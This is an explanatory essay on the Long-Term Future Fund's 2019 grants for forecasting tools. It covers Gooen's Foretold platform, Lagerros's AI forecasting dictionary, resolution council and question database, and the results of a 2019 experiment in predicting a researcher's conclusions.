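# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants for forecasting tools: Ozzie Gooen's Foretold and Jacob Lagerros's AI forecasting work

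## The grants, the case for them and the fund's own doubts

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds), made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including by reducing risks from artificial intelligence. Many of the grants were small and went to individuals. EA Funds pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. In its April 2019 round, the LTFF gave $70,000 to Ozzie Gooen, a software developer who was building a forecasting website called Foretold, and $27,000 to Jacob Lagerros, who wanted to give researchers in AI safety and policy access to very good forecasters. The LTFF is now closing, and its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back. EA Funds has opened a new fund with a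 similar remit, which, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, still supports forecasting.

A forecasting platform is a website where people record predictions on set questions. Once the answer to a question is known, someone resolves it by deciding how it turned out, and the site scores each forecast against that outcome. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 87% scores 0.017 if the event happens and 0.757 if it does not. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

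Over many questions, such scores separate accurate forecasters from those who are only confident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, called the best forecasters superforecasters, and people now use the word loosely for anyone of similar skill. A platform can also combine several people's forecasts into one aggregate, for instance by averaging them.

### The money

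Gooen first received money from the fund in November 2018, when a small and hurried round of $95,500 included $20,000 for him to build an online community of forecasters, researchers and data scientists. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) gives two of his sample questions: how many Google searches there would be for "reinforcement learning" in 2020, and how many people the careers charity 80,000 Hours would lead to change their plans that year. Organisations would use the answers to set priorities. The managers cited Gooen's earlier software, their own discussions with him and the value of such a project if it worked as reasons for the grant. The money covered basic setup and first tests.

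The next round was about nine times as large, partly because of an unexpected donation of about $715,000. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees and a total of $875,150. Three of the grants went to forecasting platforms or services.

| Recipient | Round | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozzie Gooen | November 2018 | $20,000 | Online forecasting community |
| Ozzie Gooen | April 2019 | $70,000 | Forecasting infrastructure, mainly Foretold |
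| Jacob Lagerros | April 2019 | $27,000 | Access to skilled forecasters for researchers |
| Anthony Aguirre | April 2019 | $70,000 | Expansion of Metaculus, an existing public forecasting site |

The three 2019 grants total $167,000, or 19.1% of the round. Including Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy would raise the share to 22.5%, but that grant paid for a researcher's time, not a tool.

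Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote the explanations for all of these 2019 grants. The manager keenest on a grant normally wrote its explanation, so it gives one person's reasons more than a joint view. The managers did vote on applications, using a spreadsheet that Habryka described in the discussion under his forum post *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). Each manager and adviser could score an application from −5 to +5, and nearly every successful one had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total above 3. Some managers felt that this favoured proposals everyone found vaguely good, so the group also tried letting each manager assign part of the budget largely at their own discretion unless a colleague objected. This second method produced almost the same list of grants.

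The fund's managers did not routinely follow up on grants. Habryka wrote that they lacked the time and that he expected to look at results when a grantee applied again. Anyone judging the two grants must therefore rely mostly on what the grantees later built and published.

### Habryka's case for Gooen

In his 2019 application, Gooen described Foretold as a tool for forecasting with full probability distributions over a range of values instead of single numbers. He wanted it to handle a thousand or more active questions. A companion project, Ken, would help organisations keep structured data, in effect private versions of Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. Members of several organisations had told him they would use Foretold once it had certain features. He expected to spend most of the money on programming, and Habryka understood the $70,000 as the cost of hiring an engineer.

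Habryka wrote that people who want to improve the long-term future are confused about what counts as progress and which specific problems need solving, although they can already see many technical and conceptual problems in the way. He argued that progress on such problems takes many people, who need ways to work together and record what they have achieved. He thought better online platforms could provide these and that many easy improvements remained, which was why he had chosen to work on LessWrong and two related forums. He thought forecasting platforms in particular had already shown promise, citing Tetlock's recent research and older work by the economist Robin Hanson.

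The rest of the case for the grant concerned Gooen himself. He had built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell is a probability distribution, and Habryka thought it was innovative and very well made. Habryka had also talked with him often and trusted his judgement in this field. Gooen published his thinking, so others could build on it even if Foretold found no users.

The opening steps of Habryka's argument would support a better wiki or forum just as well as a forecasting site. Only the evidence from Tetlock and Hanson supports forecasting in particular, and he gave it one sentence. He acknowledged that he had not had time to write up his general thoughts on forecasting platforms and hoped to do so in a later post. His Metaculus writeup referred readers to the short summary under Gooen's name, and he wrote that his main reasons for funding Lagerros were much the same. Most of the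 case for the grants to Gooen, Metaculus and Lagerros, which totaled $167,000, was therefore based on one brief list of reasons.

### What Tetlock's tournaments showed

According to Habryka, Tetlock's work showed that a simple prediction platform can outperform "major governmental institutions like the CIA". The published record supports a narrower claim. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a tournament on geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, clearly beat the competing research teams. The comparison with government analysts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where people with access to classified material traded on some of the same questions. The project's best combined forecasts were more accurate than that market. This is impressive for amateurs working from public information, but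 they beat one internal market, not the CIA's finished analysis. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, attributed part of the gap to the project's better method of combining forecasts. When the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts had.

It is also doubtful that the Good Judgment Project's results came from its software. In July 2019 Lagerros published *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, an edited transcript of a discussion between Gooen and a sceptic, the LessWrong contributor Vaniver. Vaniver pointed out that software was a small part of the project compared with the selection of good forecasters. Gooen said that the project had used another company's software. If Tetlock's results came mostly from selection, they are better evidence for Lagerros's plan to bring proven forecasters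 to researchers than for a new website.

Hanson's work concerns prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Habryka claimed only that it showed ways such markets could help with some interesting problems. This is weak support for Foretold, because Gooen was not building a prediction market and had little enthusiasm for such markets. He told Vaniver that they had a poor legal position in the United States, that it was hard to give people an incentive to forecast the right questions, and that private information was another problem. He preferred sites where forecasters earn a reputation through their track record.

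### The case for Lagerros

Lagerros proposed a private platform to give AI safety and policy researchers direct access to a pool of forecasters as good as superforecasters. Researchers' time was scarce, and people newer to effective altruism, with excellent calibration but less valuable alternative uses for their time, could do some of their work. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) In his one-line summary, he promised existential-risk researchers, who study threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, "superforecasting ability with minimal overhead". His goal is more concrete than Gooen's, with a named group of users and a service they could accept or decline.

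Lagerros asked the LTFF for food, board, travel and runway, meaning enough money to take risks and pursue unexpected opportunities over roughly the following year. The grant did not pay for the platform directly. He already had a half-time salary from another programme, EA Grants, and money for project expenses from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risks. He had since left a master's programme to work on the project full time, which had caused logistical trouble with other funders.

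Habryka said he had not assessed the grant in detail. He knew that Lagerros had competently co-directed a 2016 conference in Oxford and had written some thoughtful essays, and he liked the people Lagerros was working with, including Gooen and the Metaculus team. He otherwise relied on BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford University, which had both looked into the project more closely. That was reasonable for a busy volunteer considering a $27,000 grant, but it means the LTFF's decision adds little independent evidence that the plan was sound. Habryka's writeup does not give FHI's or BERI's reasons.

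### The problem of users

Habryka's biggest concern about Gooen's work, and about prediction platforms generally, was that it is very hard to get people to use them. He gave two examples. Trike Apps built PredictionBook, a site for recording and scoring one's own predictions, but then struggled to find users. Guesstimate, despite its quality, faltered because of low user numbers and a lack of interest from industry customers.

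One of the examples, Trike Apps, was founded by Matt Fallshaw, who chaired the fund when it made Gooen's grants. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* names him as chair, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) records that he did not leave until mid-2019. The other example was Guesstimate, Gooen's previous product. Gooen wrote under *Long-Term Future Fund* that he had once hoped it could both be a business and serve effective altruists. He came to think this exceptionally difficult, because the versions that would sell were specialised, such as a tool for real estate, and would be useless for the causes he cared about.

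That history also explains why he wanted a grant. One commenter asked why the fund did not take a stake in what might be a profitable company. Habryka replied that the technology might work best on a non-profit basis, and that it would be legally awkward for a charity to hold shares. Gooen said he was planning over 10 to 30 years, and that building a business first could easily take 6 to 20 of those years. The choice is coherent, but a company without customers quickly finds out that it has a problem, whereas a grant-funded project can go on for years if its backers remain confident. Gooen's proposed short-term measures were user activity, upvotes on LessWrong and comments from researchers, none of which would show that a forecast had improved anyone's decision.

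Habryka answered his own doubt by arguing that many attempts would fail on the way to good platforms, so a funder should not read too much into any one failure. He also offered the Good Judgment Project as a counterexample, since it seemed to have a steady supply of people making predictions. But according to Gooen, the project paid about 125 of its best forecasters to answer questions for clients, and a group of them cost a client around $100,000. People will forecast regularly for money and status, but it was still unknown whether busy researchers would do so unpaid on a new site.

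Later events do not settle the question. PredictionBook's niche survived: *Fatebook* describes a newer tool as in many ways PredictionBook's successor, and that tool let users import their old questions and scores. Prediction markets reached a far larger public around the US election of 2024, when daily American downloads passed 100,000 for the Kalshi app and 50,000 for Polymarket's. Fortune (2025) found that both figures had dropped by well over 90% by June 2025. Trading on the two markets grew strongly again later that year, much of it on sport. This demand for betting on elections and matches is weak evidence that a research institute would want forecasts about its own work.

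### Vaniver's objections

Vaniver doubted that a lack of software was holding forecasting back. He argued that prediction markets are fairly easy to run, yet the places where one would most want them had not adopted them, and not for lack of an engineer. He cited a saying from game design that a game that is no fun with rough artwork will be no fun when finished. Similarly, if forecasting met a strong need, the crude early sites should already have succeeded.

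Gooen answered that the early sites were too crude to count as a fair trial. He estimated that PredictionBook had taken one or two years of an engineer's time, about seven years earlier, and that Metaculus had taken three to five. A listener gave an example of a simple task that no site supported, in which four friends who wonder when someone will next climb Everest set up a private channel in five minutes and record their probability distributions. Existing platforms also stored each question as a line of text. This made it almost impossible to manage large sets of related questions, such as the budget and staff of every effective altruist organisation for each of the next ten years. Gooen hoped to solve this by linking questions to structured data. Vaniver accepted that such features were missing and asked who wanted them, and Gooen had ideas but no firm answer.

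A harder objection was that forecasts can miss what matters. The team behind LessWrong could predict how many posts the site would have, Vaniver said, but that number has little to do with whether the site is any good. When the team had recently tried to choose a target for the quarter, they had seen how hard it was to put numbers on what they valued. Operationalisation, or turning a vague question into one precise enough to settle later, can lose what made the question matter. In weather and sport, where forecasting has worked, people do this work once and reuse it. Gooen hoped that most questions would come from reusable templates, such as the GDP of every country for every year. That would reduce the effort per question, but it would not help with the one-off judgements that Vaniver thought mattered most.

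Gooen conceded that many businesses that bought forecasts received a figure such as 87% and could not connect it to the rest of their decision-making. Vaniver thought an executive in that position would keep deciding by instinct. Gooen replied that effective altruist organisations were better prepared. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, already ran its recommendations through large spreadsheets of estimates, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recorded predictions about its grants. This persuaded Vaniver to be more hopeful about forecasting for that small community than for the general market, since making a handful of people there slightly more effective could affect a great deal of money.

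One reader of the transcript complained that forecasting infrastructure probably looks like "a bridge to nowhere" to the people it should benefit, because nobody had shown how forecasts connect to decisions. Another thought this was the wrong standard, since most research and most good essays don't change an identifiable decision either, and said it should be enough if a forecast changes someone's mind. A third held that forecasts, essays and research should all meet the stricter standard. The milder standard is fair to forecasting as a kind of research, but it fits Gooen's application less well, because he said his main aim was to help effective altruists set better priorities.

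Gooen thought the work would probably produce something useful, but that finding the useful parts could quite possibly cost too much. He saw this as a question of economics, since the forecasts must be worth more than the combined cost of building the system, recruiting forecasters, and writing and resolving the questions. He agreed that he would give up if one or two strong and inventive teams tried the same ideas and failed.

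### How little of the argument was about AI

The grant writeups contain little about AI, even though it is a major concern of the fund. Habryka's arguments were almost entirely about intellectual progress in general, and his reasons for funding Gooen mention AI only in the name of a forum. Lagerros's proposal lists AI safety and policy researchers as the intended users but includes no example of a question they might ask.

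Gooen's distance from AI was partly deliberate. He told Vaniver that he had been avoiding it because a system that made promising research directions obvious might speed up AI progress by five years, which could be quite bad. Vaniver saw more promise in applying forecasting to AI, and gave an example. At a conference in Asilomar, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked people to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI would not do within two years. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni named a score of 90% on the Winograd Schema, a test of whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. A system reached that score after about two and a half years, so the prediction narrowly held. Vaniver thought many people in AI would welcome more forecasts that could be checked like this. He also wondered whether an early warning of powerful AI would be worth anything if nobody did anything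 useful with it.

The value of the grants therefore depends on three questions. Would researchers and forecasters use the tools, given that PredictionBook and Guesstimate had struggled to attract them? Can anyone write the important questions about AI precisely enough to score the forecasts without losing what made the questions important? And are the forecasts useful enough to researchers to justify producing them?

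## Lagerros's tools for asking forecastable questions about AI

Lagerros's application contained no sample questions about AI, but he was already writing some with Ben Goldhaber, his partner in a small company called Parallel, or Parallel Forecast. They found it very hard to write good questions, and called operationalisation an unsolved problem in forecasting. They illustrated the difficulty with three questions.

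"Will there be a slow take-off?" asks whether AI will progress gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The question is important, but nobody could agree on what would count as a yes. A more precise version is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one year. Economic statistics could settle that, but perhaps not for decades, and Tetlock's methods depend on scoring forecasters soon enough to learn who is accurate. The third question is whether, by the end of 2020, some program would play the video game StarCraft II as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar while using less than $10,000 of publicly available computing. Forecasters could use Tetlock's methods on this question, but the answer would reveal little about take-off.

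Lagerros and Goldhaber also expected AI forecasting to need a great many questions. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had about 140 articles in its archive. If that was a tenth of what the project needed, the full set would be 1,400 articles. At 1 to 30 uncertain claims per article, that would make 1,400 to 42,000 claims. The Good Judgment Project answered roughly 500 questions in four years. At that pace, answering questions on all these claims would take 11 to 336 years.

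The estimate is very rough. The tenth is an assumption, and the whole thirtyfold range comes from a guess about the number of claims per article. The estimate also treats every claim as worth forecasting, although Lagerros and Goldhaber accepted that one could drop the less important ones. Still, the lowest figure is nearly three times the Good Judgment Project's total, and writing and testing one question could take many hours. Lagerros and Goldhaber concluded that question writers had to reuse each other's work, and their series *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduced three free tools to help them do so.

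### The dictionary

Lagerros and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) gives standard definitions for terms that question writers would otherwise have to define each time. It defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can do it better than an employee of median skill, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The entry adds the condition "with 6 months of training or less". Its examples are lift operators, whose job was automatable in 2019, and ambulance drivers and epidemiologists, whose jobs were not. The examples help because the definition doesn't specify whether the six months of training apply to the machine or to the employee.

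Improving a definition after people have used it would change the question they had answered. Parallel's *Guidelines* therefore give each release of the dictionary a version number. A writer adds a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.4" to a question, and whoever resolves the question uses that release. A tag without a number means the latest stable release, so the forecaster risks a change in the definition. Writers put a caret after a term, as in "human-level^", to show that they are not using the dictionary's meaning.

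Parallel's *Open Problems* gives "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as the main example of a broad term that remained hard to define. Parallel's makers considered numbering its several senses, choosing one, or replacing the term with narrower ones. Definitions that contain adjustable numbers caused similar trouble. One definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) requires a machine to outperform the median employee in 95% of occupations, and a different percentage could describe a very different machine. One proposed solution was to let each question state its own numbers, in the form HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000).

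### The council

Defining a question exactly does not help if nobody attempts the task. Lagerros and Goldhaber imagined a forecaster in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 a program will play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. They thought the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system, could very plausibly do this, but they said nobody had built such a program for Othello, so the forecast would count as wrong. A sensible forecaster would therefore think mostly about whether anyone would work on Othello, rather than the more interesting question of how fast AI was improving.

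Their remedy was to ask a counterfactual question. Given the AI technology of 2020 and a fixed budget, would experts be more than 95% confident that someone could build the program? Somebody has to answer that, so the pair set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of volunteers with technical expertise in AI. It would also take on three other kinds of question:

- Similarity questions ask whether results on different tests are comparable, for instance when researchers move to a new version of a game.
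- Definition questions ask what a term covers, such as how much built-in help a program can have and still count as having learned from scratch.
- Valuation questions ask for a judgement, such as how plausible a particular plan for making AI safe will seem to a chosen evaluator in three years.

The plan was for at least five members of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to meet about once a quarter and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Lagerros and Goldhaber expected each batch of questions to take each member five to nine hours, or 25 to 45 hours in total for a panel of five. According to its request form, the council would tell applicants within a week whether it could take a case. Organisations could also ask for private verdicts for internal use.

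A council makes more questions answerable, but forecasters then have to predict its members' opinions. Lagerros and Goldhaber recognised this, and wanted evaluators whose judgements would track the facts closely enough that forecasters could concentrate on the facts. The council also had to exist when a question was due to be answered, but its first round was to last about a year and some of the questions ran longer.

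### The database and its list of faults

The last tool was a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed resolution rules, background data and a rating for how well each question avoided known faults. Lagerros and Goldhaber had found these faults in most earlier public sets of AI questions and in many of their own.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | "AGI" |
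| Underspecification | The rules do not cover some outcomes | Software transcribes speech better than people in some settings and worse in most others |
| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but misses the point | The US government nationalises General Motors, which has a self-driving research division, and so has "nationalised an AI lab" |
| Trivial pathway | The answer depends mostly on something the writer did not care about | No strong team tries to build a superhuman player of Angry Birds |
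| Failed parameter tuning | A badly chosen number makes the question uninteresting | Will the world spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2021? |
| Bad incentives | The best-scoring answer is not what the forecaster believes | Will the world end in 2024? |

The last fault arises because forecasters can receive a score only if the world does not end. The Brier score then penalizes them more the higher the probability they gave to it ending, so they get the best score by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

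Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because a question can have this fault and still be perfectly precise. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, had proposed a test for it. Let E be the important event and Y the outcome named in the question. A good question makes both P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) close to 1. The forecast itself is

P(Y) = P(Y | E)P(E) + P(Y | not E)P(not E),

which is sure to be close to P(E) only if both conditions hold. Suppose that E has a 10% chance, that Y happens 90% of the time when E does, and that Y happens 30% of the time when E does not. The correct forecast for Y is then 36%, and three quarters of that comes from cases in which the important event never occurs.

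### One question from vague to resolvable

Suppose someone wants to know whether neural networks will soon be good at school mathematics. The database turns this into a question with a date and a threshold: by 2021, will a neural model score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam? That is still too loose, since exams differ, researchers may lose interest in the chosen one, and a capable laboratory may never try it. The full rule gives three ways to reach a yes:

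1. There is a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70% on the set of problems in a particular DeepMind paper of 2019.
2. A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried.
3. A neural model achieves a result on another test that a council considers equally impressive, with 95% confidence.

The named problem set removes most of the ambiguity. The second route covers the Othello problem, and the third allows for a change of test. Lagerros and Goldhaber rated the question's robustness as high.

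However, the two added routes can only change the question's answer from no to yes. In Dafoe's terms, they raise P(Y | E), the chance of a yes when the important progress has happened, but they don't prevent a yes when it hasn't. A model could reach 70% because its makers had tuned it to that one set of problems, and Lagerros and Goldhaber said they had no good general solution to this. Two of the three routes also need a council, and "by 2021" could mean the start or the end of that year.

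### What people used

Much of this work grew out of Metaculus AI, a separate section of Metaculus for questions about AI. In *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* (January 2019), Lagerros asked for test users for a site meant to support organisations working on AI safety and policy. Superforecasters and researchers from OpenAI and UC Berkeley had already joined. He offered prizes of $400 and $200 every two weeks for the best comments. Lagerros's *The AI Fermi Prize* (2019) announced the same prizes on Metaculus AI, so this was almost certainly the site in the invitation. The organisers ran four rounds before announcing a short break in March.

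Lagerros and Goldhaber also ran online sessions. About 20 people had already tried them, according to *AI forecasting online workshop*, an invitation to a session that May. In each session, between 4 and 12 people made their own forecasts, worked through the question together in a shared document and then forecast again. They tested the wording by asking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would still need the question clarified. The organisers thought the sessions made questions much clearer, but worried about groupthink.

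Metaculus AI is the closest known match for the private platform in Lagerros's application, and it was running before the LTFF announced his grant. There is no public sign of a separate service that gave researchers direct access to a pool of forecasters. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used a set of 259 questions, 90 of them from Metaculus AI, and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred.

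The dictionary and the council seem to have been little used. The dictionary's site still shows version 0.3.0 and describes it as not yet stable, although Parallel reported that another researcher, David Manheim, was developing it further. There is no public sign that the council ever issued a verdict. When Open Philanthropy commissioned a new list of AI questions around 2023, the writers defined "automation" and other terms themselves. They kept the idea of a "resolution council" and left many questions to one, but somebody would first have to set it up.

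BERI paid for most of this work. It funded the dictionary, the council's operations and the pair's wider forecasting work, while the LTFF's $27,000 supported Lagerros himself. On his forum profile, jacobjacob, he credited both grants with making much of his writing possible. The LTFF therefore deserves some, but not all, of the credit for the tools.

Open Philanthropy also gave Metaculus a $100,000 contract for forecasts about machine learning (Good Ventures, *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, 2019). Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the site in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Some of the questions looked more than six years ahead, so the other 42 were not all failures. But Metaculus clearly failed with some AI questions. It resolved Anthony's *What will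 be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema* (2018) as "Ambiguous" after 77 people had forecast it. It also annulled, without scoring, Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about forecasting on the site itself that had attracted 185 forecasters.

### Automated question writing in 2026

Language models have since made ordinary questions much easier to produce. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents with web search write and resolve questions. The agents started from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, drafted 14,073 rough questions and added precise rules to each. Other agents then checked every question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it later. Only questions with top marks on all three checks were kept,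 and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. The system produced these 1,499 questions in six days, which is about three times as many as the Good Judgment Project answered in four years and slightly more than the low end of Lagerros and Goldhaber's estimate.

An expert checked the results by resolving 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Three needed annulling, and the system had resolved four incorrectly, including two of those three. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 4% of all the questions needed annulling and about 5% of the automatic resolutions were wrong. They estimated that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, but with only 100 questions checked, the system's true annulment rate could be as high as 8.4%. The comparison also favours the system because all its questions were due within about three months, which left less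 time for something unexpected to spoil them. In a separate review, outside forecasters rejected 8% of a sample as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The agents did worst when they had to search a database or confirm that an obscure event had not happened. Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. Ambiguity, gaps in the rules and the work of writing questions are therefore much smaller obstacles than they were in 2019.

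The system does much less to check whether a question matters. Its designers treated usefulness for decisions as a secondary aim, because it depends on who is deciding. AI was not among the 12 topics they found in the questions. They left questions about AI development to future work, along with conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a policy. The checks also favour events that an agent can look up within months. A question about whether a particular researcher will find a safety plan plausible in three years would probably fail them, because there would be no answer until someone asked the researcher.

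## Foretold and the 2019 experiment in predicting a researcher's conclusions

In October 2019 Gooen opened a trial version of Foretold to the effective altruism and LessWrong communities. He had spent much of the previous year programming it, and Lagerros had helped with the product and the scoring. Gooen had raised $90,000 for the project from his two LTFF grants and had spent about $25,000 of it, mostly on programming and design contractors.

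### What Foretold offered

Foretold accepted probability distributions of any shape, while most forecasting sites of the time accepted a probability for a yes-or-no question or a fairly simple curve for a number. A user could type "5 to 20", as in Guesstimate, and get a curve over roughly that range, or combine several curves into one with more than one peak.

Groups could also keep their questions private. Gooen had spoken to several effective altruist organisations that made internal forecasts, nearly all in Google Docs, and he thought the lack of easy private communities was one of the main things holding them back. Bots could submit forecasts through a programming interface, and the site scored each bot separately. Gooen hoped people would use the interface to create and resolve questions automatically and to set up new experiments.

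He had considered adding these features to an existing platform, but his plans were ambitious, and he had found it very hard to join a group and get it to change its priorities dramatically. He also wanted a site for trying out different methods, whereas he described Metaculus as one well-tuned way of working through a single large list of questions. Foretold also showed users each other's predictions, which Metaculus hid, and that difference mattered in the experiment described below.

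At release, people were using Foretold for personal questions, internal predictions at FHI, a tournament on the results of an upcoming survey of effective altruists, and a few small experiments. In 2020, Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer-style effort on COVID-19, also used it. Its forecasters advised governments that asked for help, and advised a vaccine company on where to run trials with as many as 100,000 participants. One of them built a tool for drawing distributions by hand and sending them to Foretold. It is not publicly known how much of the team's advice depended on the site. These uses partly answer Habryka's worry about finding users, but most were small projects by people close to Gooen, and the site has since closed.

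### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

The most detailed evidence on whether forecasts are worth their cost comes from an experiment that Lagerros, Gooen and their colleagues ran on Foretold in 2019, with money from BERI and the LTFF. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, published that December, describes the design and results. In the method, which the organisers called amplification, forecasters predict what a trusted evaluator would conclude, so that a few real evaluations can support estimates on many questions.

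The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for testing the reliability of books by checking some of their claims. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added one about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe did. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate.

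Her estimates were usually distributions over the range from 0% to 100%, showing where she thought her probability for a claim would end up after more research. For example, she might think a claim 60% likely to be true but expect ten more hours of research to move that figure to anywhere between 40% and 80%.

Forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research and explained their reasoning in comments. They received a fixed sum for taking part, plus a bonus based on how far they beat the aggregate, a simple average of everyone's forecasts.

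Van Nostrand then spent six hours researching eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. She could read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but the organisers had removed their probabilities and general opinions to avoid swaying her. After she settled on her answers, she saw the full forecasts and had the chance to revise, but chose not to. To check her consistency, she later spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new distributions. The organisers found her highly consistent, which makes her conclusions a stable target for forecasters but doesn't show that they are correct.

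### Why random sampling saves the evaluator's time

Suppose there are 100 claims and the evaluator has time for ten. If she picks the ten at random after the forecasts are in, each claim has a 10% chance of counting. A forecaster who would work carefully for $5 on a claim that was certain to count would need a possible $50 on one with a 10% chance. The expected payment per claim is still $5 and the total is still $500, but at 45 minutes per claim, the evaluator works for 7.5 hours instead of 75.

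Forecasters can't tell which claims will be evaluated, so they have a reason to work on all of them. The ten evaluations also show roughly how far to trust the forecasts on the other 90. Sampling saves the evaluator's time, but the prize money still has to grow with the number of claims.

The experiment barely used this advantage, because Van Nostrand evaluated eight claims out of ten. It tested whether forecasters could predict her conclusions, but not whether the method would work with hundreds of claims and only a few evaluations.

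### The logarithmic score

The organisers measured accuracy with a version of the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below it. In base 2, which fits the organisers' own comparisons, some typical scores are:

| Probability given to the true outcome | Score |
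|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.5 |
| 50% | −1 |
| 5% | −4.3 |
| 1% | −6.6 |

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and states it as p, the expected score is q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. A confident mistake can never make the Brier score worse than 1, but the logarithmic score falls without limit as the probability given to the truth approaches zero.

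This makes averaging forecasts very effective. If one forecaster assigns 50% to the truth and another assigns 2%, they score −1 and −5.6, or −3.3 on average. Their combined forecast of 26% scores −1.9, although neither has learned anything. Scoring a whole distribution is more complicated, but a forecast that is too narrow can still score very badly, and mixing in other people's forecasts usually widens it.

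### The results

The organisers recruited 19 forecasters through a mailing list, effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. Some were as skilled as superforecasters, while others were good with numbers but had little forecasting experience. After this round, the organisers ran a modified version of the experiment with workers from Positly, a website that supplies people for surveys and similar small tasks.

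| Source of the forecast | Average logarithmic score | Return per unit of cost, compared with asking Van Nostrand |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates | About −4 | Starting point |
| Online crowdworkers | About −4 | Negative |
| 19 forecasters from the organisers' network | About −0.5 | 72–73% |

In base 2, a gap of 3.5 points means the network forecasters typically gave about 11 times as much probability to Van Nostrand's eventual answer as the crowdworkers did. Both groups found the same questions hard, and a question's difficulty had no visible connection to the importance she had assigned it.

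Most of the network group's improvement over her first estimates came from the first two predictions on each question. The organisers suggested several reasons. The first person to answer most questions was also one of the best forecasters. Later forecasters could see the current average and may have stayed close to it. Alternatively, most of the benefit may have come from adding uncertainty, which needed only two or three forecasts.

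The last explanation would make the result much less impressive. If Van Nostrand's quick estimates scored badly mainly because they were too narrow, she could easily have widened them herself. The organisers noticed that forecasters would have scored better by mixing their distributions with a flat one. Comparing the group with a widened version of her first estimates would show how much the forecasters knew.

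### Was it worth the cost?

The organisers compared what the forecasters added with what Van Nostrand's own research added:

benefit/cost = (forecasters' information gain ÷ evaluator's information gain) ÷ (forecasters' cost ÷ evaluator's cost).

They measured both gains from her first estimates and gave more weight to the important claims. For this calculation they treated the mean of her final distribution as the truth. Getting an aggregate forecast from the 19 people cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, puts the benefit/cost ratio at 72% in one place and 73% in another. Multiplying by 1.2 shows that the forecasters supplied about 87% as much information as her research did.

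The crowdworkers did worse on this measure than her own first estimates, because the means of their forecasts were further from her answers. Their logarithmic score was very slightly better than hers, probably because their average forecast was more spread out.

By these numbers, someone who wanted ten claims checked would have done better to pay Van Nostrand to check them all. The organisers replied that a ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile when the evaluator has no more time available, since forecasters can work in parallel. The forecasters' notes may also speed up the evaluator's research. Van Nostrand thought the notes had saved her between zero and one hour per question, but she had not kept the records needed to calculate an average.

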